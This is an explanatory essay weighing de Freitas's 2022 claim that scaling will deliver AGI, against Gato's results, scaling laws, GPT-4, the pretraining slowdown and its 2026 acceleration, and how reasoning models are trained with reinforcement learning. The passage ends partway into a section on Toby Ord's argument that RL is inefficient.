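# How Nando de Freitas's 2022 claim that scaling will deliver AGI has held up

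## What did de Freitas claim in May 2022, and what was it based on?

Nando de Freitas is a machine learning researcher who taught at the University of British Columbia and Oxford before joining DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, in 2014. He was a research director there on 14 May 2022, when he posted a short Twitter thread that began: "My opinion: It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" The game was the long effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He went on to list several problems and wrote that solving them would deliver AGI. He moved to Microsoft AI in September 2024, and its staff profile, *Nando de Freitas* (2025), lists him as a vice president.

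AGI here means AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do, though people in the debate define it differently. Fortune (2025) describes a system as capable as an individual human at most cognitive tasks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, an essay answering de Freitas, asked for AI at least as good, resourceful and wide-ranging as human intelligence. Tristan Greene, a journalist who argued with de Freitas in The Next Web, put the most weight on the ability to learn new things without prior training. A system could therefore meet Fortune's definition without meeting Greene's, and de Freitas did not say which definition he meant.

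### Gato

The thread came two days after DeepMind released Gato, a project that de Freitas had overseen from the start. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna et al., 2022) describes Gato as a single neural network that used the same parameters to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers in a network that are set by training. Gato had about 1.2 billion of them, which was small even then compared with the 540 billion in Google's language model PaLM.

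The method was to make every kind of data look like text. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are numbered fragments of text, and it learns by predicting the next one. Reed and colleagues extended the numbering:

- Text used a vocabulary of 32,000 word fragments.
- A button press became a whole number below 1,024.
- Joint positions and forces are continuous, so the team squeezed each reading into the range from −1 to 1, sorted it into one of 1,024 bins, and numbered the bins from 32,000 upwards, just past the end of the text vocabulary.
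- Images went in as squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and a small image network turned each square into a list of numbers that could sit in the sequence beside the other tokens.

The result was one long stream, which a transformer (the network design behind GPT-3) could process much as it would a paragraph. A model that handles several kinds of data is called multimodal.

Gato then went through pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. For each stretch of the stream, training pushed down this quantity:

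loss = −Σ m(l) · log p(token l | all earlier tokens)

Here p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, and m(l) is 1 for text and for an agent's actions and 0 for everything else. So Gato was trained to predict text and actions, but not what it would see. The recorded actions in the simulated tasks came from specialist programs. Each had learned its own task by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and training adjusts it towards whatever earns a reward. Gato copied the specialists, mostly from episodes in which they had done well, and did not learn by trial and error itself.

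To use Gato on a task, the team first fed it a recorded demonstration to identify the task, then the first observation from the game or robot. Gato generated an action one token at a time, the game or robot carried it out, and the new observation was added to the end of the stream.

DeepMind trained Gato on 604 tasks. Reed and colleagues scored it on each task using a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the specialist for that task, and it passed 50 on more than 450 tasks, about three quarters. On Atari, it matched or beat the average human in 23 games. The team also trained a network of the same size on Atari alone, and it beat the average human in 44 games, so at this size training on many tasks made Atari performance worse. Reed and colleagues took the gap as a sign that a larger Gato would do better. But Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as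 You Might Think* noted that Gato rarely did as well as other systems of the time.

The result closest to the thread's claim is a comparison of models with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. After the same amount of training data, the larger models scored higher on average. This is decent evidence that size helped, over a fifteenfold range, on tasks the models had trained on. It is little evidence about AGI, partly because three model sizes are few to extrapolate from. The scores also measure how close a model comes to existing specialists, so higher scores lead towards one network that matches 604 narrow programs, each on its own task.

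New tasks are a better test, and Gato's results on them were mixed. Reed and colleagues kept four tasks out of training. Ideally, Gato would have learned each one from a demonstration in its prompt, but it could process only 1,024 tokens at a time, and early trials of this approach in new environments brought no significant improvement. So they fine-tuned a mid-sized version, training it further on a limited number of examples of each new task. Broad pretraining helped most on two of the four. On a third, pretraining only on data from the same simulator worked just as well. On the fourth, the Atari game Boxing, a network with no pretraining seemed to do better than any of the pretrained ones.

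The robotics results were better. In simulated block stacking, larger models needed fewer demonstrations to adapt. On the real arm, Gato had been trained only to stack red blocks on blue ones. After 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, under three hours of data, it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a system trained from scratch. This is real transfer, but between two block-stacking tasks. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (October 2022) concluded that Gato did not yet fully benefit from sharing one network across tasks, and treated large gains from further scaling as a hypothesis.

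Reed and colleagues made a weaker claim than de Freitas soon would. They concluded that by scaling up and refining the same approach "we can build a useful general-purpose agent". According to a passage that Downes reposted, an interviewer asked two of them, Jackie Kay and Scott Reed, whether Gato was heading towards AGI. Neither would make a prediction, and Reed said only that "hopefully we get there someday".

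### The thread

De Freitas was responding to Greene's article in The Next Web, *DeepMind's astounding new 'Gato' AI makes me fear humans will never achieve AGI* (2022), published on 13 May. Greene compared Gato to a games console that stores 600 games, rather than one game that people can play 600 ways, and called it a neat bundle of narrow, pre-trained models. This is wrong about how Gato was built, since it was one network with one set of weights. The comparison is more accurate about Gato's behaviour, because the Boxing result is roughly what one would expect from such a console. Greene thought AGI would probably not arrive in our lifetimes.

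De Freitas answered the next day. After the slogan, he listed eight things the work was now about. He ended the list with an ellipsis and did not explain the items. The table gives each item's usual meaning in the field, next to what Reed and colleagues reported about Gato.

| Item in the thread | Ordinary meaning | Gato in May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Bigger | More parameters | 1.2 billion, a limit the team chose so that Gato could steer a robot in real time |
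| Safer | Less harmful or unintended behaviour | The team called tools for reducing harm from such agents "relatively underdeveloped" |
| Compute efficient | More ability from the same amount of calculation | The cost of the transformer's attention step grew with the square of the input's length |
| Faster at sampling | Less delay in producing each output | The robot task ran at 20 steps a second |
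| Smarter memory | Better use of what came earlier | 1,024 tokens, sometimes only a few moments of a game |
| More modalities | More kinds of input and output | Text, images, button presses and joint movements; Gato could read images but not produce them |
| Innovative data | New sources of training material | No web-sized collection of recorded actions existed; the team suggested learning from online video |
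| On/offline | Learning from fresh experience (online) or from a stored record (offline) | Offline only, by imitation |

The list is close to the Gato team's own account of Gato's limitations. Only the first item is about size, and some of the others are harder to achieve with a bigger model. A bigger model is slower and costs more to run, which is why the team had kept Gato small.

In the second post de Freitas made the claim itself: "Solving these scaling challenges is what will deliver AGI." He said that research on these problems was needed, and gave as an example S4, a network design for handling very long sequences. He wrote that philosophy about symbols was not needed. This was a jab at one side of an old dispute, which holds that intelligence needs built-in machinery for explicit symbols and rules, such as logic or code. Some on that side work on neurosymbolic AI, which joins such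 machinery to neural networks. De Freitas replied that symbols are "tools in the world" which big networks can create and manipulate without trouble. That seems to allow for a network that writes and runs computer code, but he denied that anyone must settle the theory of symbols first.

He closed by naming people he agreed with. He wrote that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, "is right", without saying about what. Sutskever was a prominent believer in large networks, but he had also posted that February that they might be slightly conscious, so the remark is poor evidence of de Freitas's views on scaling. De Freitas also agreed with Rich Sutton, whose 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that general methods which exploit growing computing power end up beating methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. De Freitas called the lesson sweet and said he had learned it a decade earlier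 from Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer.

Reed and colleagues had also cited Sutton's history, along with scaling laws, which are empirical formulas for how a model's prediction error falls as size, data or computing power grows. De Freitas's thread therefore had more support than one robot arm's results. But the scaling laws described prediction error, mainly in language models, and extending them to AGI was his own conjecture.

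### The first replies

Much of the press reported only the slogan. Slashdot's *DeepMind Unveils 'Gato' AI Capable of Completing a Wide Range of Complex Tasks*, quoting The Independent, said de Freitas believed that Gato "needs to just be scaled up" to rival human intelligence. TweakTown's *Google DeepMind claims they're close to achieving human-level AI* reported that AGI was "all but here". Ulanoff, in *Game of Tweets*, read more carefully and pointed out that de Freitas himself had said scale, efficiency and good enough memory were still missing. TweakTown's "all but here" is hard to reconcile with press reports that de Freitas conceded AI was still far from passing a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation.

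Greene also focused on the slogan. In The Next Web, he called it "pretty hard-to-misinterpret" and said that Gato, the image generator DALL-E and GPT-3 could not produce solid results consistently. He doubted that scaling would fix this, partly because human problems often have no single solution to train towards. He feared that AGI was decades away, perhaps centuries. By June, Greene (2022) guessed that it would arrive in the early-to-mid 2100s and expected it to take "an entirely new conceptual approach to machine learning".

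Marcus wrote the more substantial reply. He named the hypothesis "Scaling-Uber-Alles" but admitted that the name was "not entirely fair", because de Freitas knew that "you can't just make the models bigger and hope for success". Marcus objected that de Freitas's list contained nothing from cognitive psychology, linguistics or philosophy, apart perhaps from "smarter memory".

Marcus cited a series of strange errors as evidence. When asked for a red cube on top of a blue cube, the image generator DALL-E 2 got the arrangement wrong, which Marcus thought directly contradicted the claim that big networks have no trouble with symbols. He wrote that critics had documented such failures since 1988, and that the failures had persisted as models grew from millions of parameters to trillions. He also thought Sutton was only half right, because most of the world's software still ran on knowledge that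 people had written in by hand, and success on some problems did not guarantee that the same strategy would solve the rest.

That last point is sound, but it also weakens Marcus's argument. Predicting that these errors will persist because they have persisted since 1988 is also an extrapolation from the past, and larger models could be used to test it. His best support came from Murray Shanahan, a DeepMind researcher, who saw "very little in Gato" to suggest that scale alone would lead to human-level generalisation. Shanahan was right, judging by the evidence in the Gato paper. Marcus kept up his campaign, and more than three years later he declared victory in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*.

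### Two readings of the claim

The disagreement over the thread was partly about which of two claims de Freitas had made.

Read narrowly, the claim is that making existing models bigger will be enough to produce AGI. If so, models should keep getting more capable as they grow, and mistakes like the misplaced cubes should become rarer without any change of method. The claim would be weakened if a far larger model kept making the same mistakes, or if developers began to gain more from new kinds of data and training than from added size.

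On the broad reading, AGI will follow once researchers solve all the problems on the list within deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Later in 2022 Marcus described the view similarly, saying that de Freitas thought AI needed no paradigm shift, though he added that de Freitas had never replied to him. Someone who holds this view expects memory, data and learning methods to be real obstacles that researchers will overcome with neural networks. A new training method that made models much more capable would therefore be evidence against the narrow claim and for the broad one. The broad claim would be in doubt if a system had ample memory, every useful modality and the ability to learn as it went, but still could not do what an ordinary person can. It would also be in doubt if AGI arrived through a design that did its central reasoning outside the network, using rules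 that people had written.

The broad reading fits the text better, since seven of the eight items are about something other than parameter count. It is also much harder to disprove, because "innovative data" could cover nearly any new training material and the ellipsis leaves room for items nobody had thought of. Because the claim is conditional, the absence of AGI does not refute it while some of the problems remain unsolved. De Freitas gave no deadline for solving them and no test for recognising AGI.

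## Did larger models keep getting better after 2022?

Larger models did keep getting better after 2022, though unevenly, and size was only part of the reason. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a big improvement in 2023. For nearly three years after it, the pretraining behind OpenAI's main models hardly improved, and the models got better for other reasons. In early 2026, pretraining began to improve quickly. GPT-4 supports the narrow reading of de Freitas's claim, but the years that followed count against it. Whether 2026 supports it depends on whether size or better methods caused the change.

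### What a scaling law predicts

Scaling laws forecast a model's loss, which is its prediction error averaged over all the tokens in a text. Gato was trained to reduce the same kind of error. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example "I really like chocolate". A model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.5 would score 0.69 on that word (the negative natural logarithm of 0.5), and one that gave it 0.9 would score 0.11, so lower is better. Developers also call the average loss "log-perplexity".

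Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that when a team has enough data and picks the right size of model for its budget, the loss follows a simple formula:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

C is the computing power used for training, and C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as how the text is cut into tokens. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a drop of about 11%. Each further tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by the same proportion, so a loss that starts at 1.00 falls to 0.89, then 0.79, then 0.71. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. The exponent has held up well. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys later work and reports a value near 0.05 in nearly every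 study that fitted this form.

Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the top of the range they tested, but noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Later versions of the formula add a floor, L = L∞ + A·C^−α, where L∞ is the loss that no amount of compute removes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats even this version as a local description of the data, because different experiments give different slopes.

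A lower loss does not guarantee a matching gain in ability. The loss is an average over all tokens, so it can fall because a model has got better at punctuation or at arithmetic. Differences in accuracy also compound over long tasks. On a task of 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 12% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 82% of the time. A modest improvement in prediction could therefore produce a sudden jump on one task and no visible change on another.

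### ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, six months after the thread. It combined scale, in the form of a large pretrained model from the GPT-3.5 series, with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer.

In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the pretrained model and the version trained further with human feedback did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions. This suggests that ChatGPT's knowledge also came mainly from pretraining, and that human feedback mostly changed how it used that knowledge in conversation. ChatGPT's popularity is therefore weak evidence for the narrow reading of de Freitas's claim, since a model of the same size without the feedback would have been much harder to talk to.

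GPT-4, released in March 2023, was a better test because OpenAI predicted its final loss shortly after training began. The team trained small models by the same method, using at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a scaling law that levels off at a minimum loss. They used it to predict GPT-4's loss on internal code that was not in the training data, and the prediction was accurate. The method stayed fixed while the compute grew, so this is about as clear a success as the narrow reading has had.

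The team also tried to forecast GPT-4's programming ability, measured by the share of short problems it would solve. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published forecast for one group was very accurate, and most of the other forecasts were nearly as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

GPT-4's scores against GPT-3.5 were mostly much higher, with some exceptions:

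| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated bar exam | about 10th percentile | about 90th percentile |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval, short programming problems | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| Graduate Record Examination, writing | 4 out of 6 | 4 out of 6 |
| AMC 10, a school mathematics contest | 36 out of 150 | 30 out of 150 |

These scores are weaker evidence for scaling than the loss forecast, because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, data and training compute, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain over GPT-3.5 came from size. OpenAI acknowledged in the same report that GPT-4 still made up facts, could take in only a limited amount of text and did not learn from experience. The last two limitations correspond to "smarter memory" and "on/offline" on de Freitas's list, and a bigger model had not fixed them.

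### Marcus's three warnings

In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, Marcus said scaling might fail for lack of data, for lack of compute, or because larger models might not do better on some important tasks. He thought any one of these problems would make a paradigm shift necessary.

On data, Marcus pointed to a proof by William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen that language models of the time were poorly suited to learning meaning from text without an infeasible amount of it, though he thought the proof made too many assumptions to be conclusive. A shortage of data may have contributed to the slow progress in the years after GPT-4, but it did not end the gains from pretraining, since OpenAI's loss fell sharply in 2026. OpenAI measured that loss on code, so the result shows less about other kinds of text.

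The warning about compute was based on a manuscript by Miguel Solano, to which Marcus was contributing. It estimated that scaling up models until they mastered BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, would take just over a quarter of the electricity that the United States used in 2022. The worry was reasonable if training methods stayed the same, because halving the loss would then take a million times the compute. But methods have changed. *Logarithmic-time Schedules*, for example, cites newer training algorithms that match the usual one with 1.3 to 1.4 times less compute. GPT-4's results can't be used to check the BIG-bench estimate directly, because OpenAI excluded the benchmark after discovering that parts of it were in the training data.

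Marcus cited an experiment as evidence that performance on some tasks does not improve with model size. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether language models understand what people imply. For example, if Esther asks Juan to a party on Friday and he replies that he has to work, he means no. The test had 600 such examples, each in six wordings, and a model passed an example if it assigned a higher probability to the right interpretation than to the wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The best model in the version Marcus read scored 80.6%, and for most models size made little difference. Marcus wrote that a ceiling near 80% on even one task this important "might spell game over for scaling".

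GPT-4 exceeded this ceiling. In a later version of the paper, Ruis and colleagues report that it scored 82.3% with one worked example in the prompt, compared with 86.2% for the average person and 92% for the best. GPT-4 reached human level when the prompt also led it to reason step by step before answering.

But the same experiment counts against the narrow reading. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and only pretraining, scored 57.7% without worked examples, while BERT, an early model about 1,600 times smaller, scored 54.8%. Five worked examples raised GPT-3's score to 68.7%, so size did help somewhat, but the models that did well had all been trained further on varied written instructions. ChatGPT scored 72.1% without examples. Ruis and colleagues concluded that large-scale pretraining alone had not yet produced this kind of understanding, though it might at a much larger scale.

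Marcus was therefore right that size alone was doing little for this task, but he was wrong that the remedy had to be a new paradigm. More training of the same kind of network on different data solved the problem, as the broad reading would predict. Tasks on which bigger models did worse were an even harder case for scaling, but GPT-4 reversed the trend on at least one of them. That task, Hindsight Neglect, tests whether a model can judge if a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out.

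### One network for everything

De Freitas's list also included "more modalities", and the field moved part of the way towards Gato. GPT-4 could read images as well as text, but it wrote only text. Reading images made little difference to most of its exam results. Its bar exam score was the same with or without them, though with images its score on the quantitative part of the Graduate Record Examination rose from about the 62nd percentile to about the 80th.

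Google trained its Gemini models, released in December 2023, on text, images, sound and video together. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, used one network to take in text, images and speech and to reply aloud. Leading models now normally use a single network for both conversation and vision.

Robot control has mostly stayed in separate versions of general models. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) represented robot movements as tokens, as Gato had, but used a model that already handled images and had been trained on much more text. Gemini Robotics (2025) likewise added robot actions to a Gemini model. Developers kept the idea of turning actions into tokens, but they specialise a general model for robots rather than build one model that chats with the public, plays Atari and stacks blocks. This gives some support to the view that broad pretraining transfers to robots, though it required new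 robot data as well as size.

### The slow years

In November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that AI companies were getting smaller returns from pretraining. By January 2025, Caputo was warning lawmakers in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that pretraining "may be hitting a wall" and that the big companies were turning to models that reason for longer before they answer.

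OpenAI's own figures, published two years later, largely support the reports. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models.

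The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI released in February 2025. The software company Weights & Biases, summarising the GPT-4.5 team's thinking, says that small improvements in loss can produce disproportionately large changes in what a model can do. As scaling laws predict, the larger model did have a better loss, about level with that of GPT-5.5 a year later. But OpenAI then built GPT-5.2 on a base model that predicted text little better than GPT-4 had, and GPT-5.2 was still more capable than GPT-4.5. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI uses to combine many tests into one score, put GPT-5 Pro at 150 in October 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro at 155 that December, each the highest score so far. GPT-4.5 is best seen as evidence that increasing size still lowered the loss but had become an expensive way to improve ability.

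The contrast between GPT-4o and o3, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, is even starker. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

Other observers also saw progress without the leaps that bigger models had once brought. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that several training runs had been much bigger than GPT-4's, but none had produced a very large jump. He estimated that progress on software tasks was still about 50% faster than its historical rate. Gains from pretraining had slowed, but judging AI as a whole by them in 2025 would have been badly misleading.

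### The turn in 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI's many techniques are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. This is close to the belief behind de Freitas's slogan, and the recent part of the loss curve is consistent with it.

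In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token had been growing by about 2% a year and was now growing by about 17%. Steady growth in compute would have slowed the decline in loss, because under a scaling law each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before.

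The exact multiple is uncertain. METR gets between four and ten depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's AI-written news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Mowshowitz mentions a worry that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its held-out sample is small.

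A bigger puzzle is that, as Techkoll reports, neither Epoch's index of model ability nor METR's sped up at the same point. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, and that this skill can raise test scores while the loss doesn't change. If they are right, OpenAI improved how its models used their predictions in the slow years, then improved the predictions themselves in the fast one.

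Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published the company's loss curve in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss is good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different data, so their loss levels cannot be compared, but the difference in trends suggests that the 2024 slowdown was at least partly specific to OpenAI and not a limit of pretraining. Raschka had argued all along that pretraining had become boring but was not plateauing.

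### Size or better methods?

More compute on an unchanged scaling law does not explain OpenAI's 2026 figures well, at least if compute had been growing steadily. If doubling compute every year had produced the old rate of improvement, a rate seven times faster would need seven doublings a year, a 128-fold increase.

But compute may not have been growing steadily. The pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then caught up in a few large steps. If so, those two years were not a fair test of size. This account fits Anthropic's steadier curve, though gw offers it as the leading explanation, not as established fact. It is hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's remark that GPT-5 was a much bigger run than GPT-4, unless much of GPT-5's extra compute went into reinforcement learning.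 gw also attributes part of the catch-up to two years of ordinary research that OpenAI applied all at once, so the account is not about size alone.

A training algorithm worth 1.4 times the compute lowers the loss by less than 2% if the scaling exponent is 0.05, so OpenAI would have needed many such improvements or a few much larger ones. The effects of scale and better methods are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small models and a lot in large ones. In his hypothetical example, mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, might save about 10% of the compute in a small training run and be worth four times the compute in one 100,000 times larger. In a case like that, the method and the added scale would each help much less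 without the other.

The broad reading of de Freitas's claim is compatible with gains from either size or better methods and data, since his list includes "compute efficient" and "innovative data" as well as "bigger". The narrow reading is right only if most of the gain came from size, which a chart of loss by date cannot show. Raschka asks for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. If the 2026 models fell on the curve that OpenAI fitted for GPT-4, size would explain their gains, while if they fell well below it, better methods and data would be the reason.

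## Do reasoning models count for or against the claim?

Reasoning models count against the narrow reading of de Freitas's claim and mostly in favour of the broad one. They became much better at mathematics and programming through a new stage of training, at a time when OpenAI was gaining little from pretraining. But developers can scale the new stage too, and it works better on a stronger pretrained model. The new stage is also a form of reinforcement learning (RL), which de Freitas listed as "on/offline". He did not describe anything like a reasoning model, though, so he deserves only part of the credit.

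### How developers train a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely with RL, to work through many intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released o1, the first well-known one, in September 2024 and published few details of its training. The Chinese company DeepSeek was more open about its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explain that they started from a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters and ran the same loop 10,400 times:

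1. Pick 32 questions, in subjects such as mathematics and coding, whose answers a program can check.
2. Have the model write 16 attempts at each question, with the reasoning first and the answer after it.
3. Score each attempt by fixed rules. A mathematical answer must match the known result, code must pass a set of tests, and the attempt must follow the required layout.
4. Compare each attempt with the others at the same question.
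5. Adjust the network so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely, with limits on how far one step can move the model.

The comparison in step 4 uses this formula:

advantage = (score − average score of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16

Suppose a correct attempt scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a starting model that already succeeds sometimes.

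R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average contestant's score. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's reasoning also grew longer during training, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Nobody had given it worked examples of these behaviors during the RL stage, but it had probably seen some in pretraining, because the data included a lot of mathematics and code and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

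o1 made a similar leap. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 averages 74% on the same contest, against 12% for GPT-4o (an appendix gives 9.3%). Choosing the best of 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring program raised o1's score to 93%. R1-Zero is the cleaner experiment, since it compares one network before and after RL, while o1 and GPT-4o may have differed in other ways.

OpenAI also published two curves for o1. Accuracy on AIME rose smoothly with the compute spent on RL, and also rose with the compute spent on answering. Both charts used a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute. OpenAI describes the first curve as the effect of more RL, although the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge took it to show the old returns to pretraining. The second curve was more novel, and *o1 a technical primer* presents it as a new frontier for Sutton's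 bitter lesson, which was about search as well as learning: a model that reasons for longer is searching for an answer, and more compute lets it search further.

### A new method or an item on the list?

The case against de Freitas is that when the gains from pretraining slowed, OpenAI did not restore progress by building a larger version of the same model. The compute figures further weaken the narrow reading of his claim. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's RL used only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. That small amount of a different kind of training produced a fivefold improvement on AIME.

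In de Freitas's defence, RL was not a new paradigm in 2022. DeepMind had built its reputation on it. In *Three seasons of RL*, an essay co-written in about 2023, Gilbert recalls a 2016 talk by DeepMind's David Silver with a slide that read only "DL + RL = AGI" (DL is deep learning). R1-Zero learned from its own fresh attempts, which is the "online" half of his phrase "on/offline". It wrote millions of these attempts, which a program marked, and they also fit "innovative data" quite well.

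This could be hindsight, since a list as loose as de Freitas's can absorb many later inventions, but there is some evidence from the time that it isn't. Reed and colleagues wrote in the Gato paper that they had trained by imitation "for simplicity" and that in principle they could have used offline or online RL. They also suggested offline RL as one way for Gato to catch up with the specialist programs it had copied. *Three seasons of RL* placed more emphasis on the need for RL than the Gato paper had, and predicted that agents like Gato would not truly generalise without collecting data online.

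De Freitas then worked on RL for language models himself. He is last author on *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023), which appeared 13 months before o1. In ReST, a language model writes many outputs, and offline RL then uses them to improve the model. The outputs are stored and can be reused, which makes ReST more efficient than typical online methods. That December, *Beyond Human Data* (2023) simplified the method and applied it to step-by-step mathematics and to code, where a program can check the result. This is much closer to how reasoning models are trained. Work on offline RL also continued in control tasks like Gato's. *Offline Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Scales to Large Models* (2024) points out that offline RL can use more data than pure imitation because it can learn from mediocre attempts as well as good ones.

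ReST is good evidence that de Freitas saw RL as part of the programme, but weaker evidence that he foresaw what RL would do. The paper came 15 months after the thread. It aimed to align outputs with human preferences, with translation as the main test, rather than to make a model think for longer. Nothing in the thread suggests that a model might improve by generating thousands of words of reasoning before answering.

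### What happens when developers scale RL?

If RL on language models soon stopped improving with compute, it would be a poor fit for a claim about scale. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on this question, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters and mathematical problems. They found that the share of problems solved follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

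R₀ is the score at the start, C is the compute spent on RL, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the score has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B at about 2, close to the value for the team's best recipe, three times C_mid gives 90% of the possible gain and ten times gives 99%. The team fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 processor hours, and it closely predicted the scores in the second half.

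RL scales predictably, but its gains level off on a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. The best recipe had a ceiling of 61% of problems solved. Longer reasoning raised the ceiling, as did a fix to the numerical precision of one part of the network. A larger model had a much higher ceiling, and it passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. For de Freitas's claim, this means that model size still mattered but had become one of several things that set how far RL could go.

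Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured the link between pretraining and RL more directly. They trained small models, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on human chess games and then used RL on chess puzzles. The models that predicted human moves best before RL were almost always the best puzzle solvers after it, with a rank correlation as strong as 0.99 at the highest RL compute. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during RL, while model size had a smaller effect. In the team's fitted estimates, the best share of the total budget to spend on RL rose from about 20% to 28% as that budget grew. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. These models are all tiny by current standards, so the percentages may not apply to leading ones, but the trends support the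 view that pretraining and RL complement each other.

Researchers still disagree about whether RL teaches a model anything new. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes one prominent view, that RL makes rare successes reliable. The evidence is that a pretrained model often catches up with its RL-trained version if both get a large number of tries. If that is all RL does, the pretrained model already has the ability and RL brings it out. This is close to what Pachocki calls "harnessing", and it would support de Freitas's claim.

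RL probably does more than strengthen what a model already tends to do. On easy puzzles, Shen and colleagues found that it mostly strengthened good moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it also promoted correct moves that had been nearly absent and reinforced some wrong ones. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the strategies in a model's answers before and after RL on mathematics. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy absent from all 16 of the original model's attempts at the same question. Sixteen attempts are too few to prove that the original model could never have found those strategies.

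### Ord's argument about information

Toby Ord thinks RL is much less efficient than pretraining, for a reason the S-curves do not show. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he counts the information available to a model from each unit of training.

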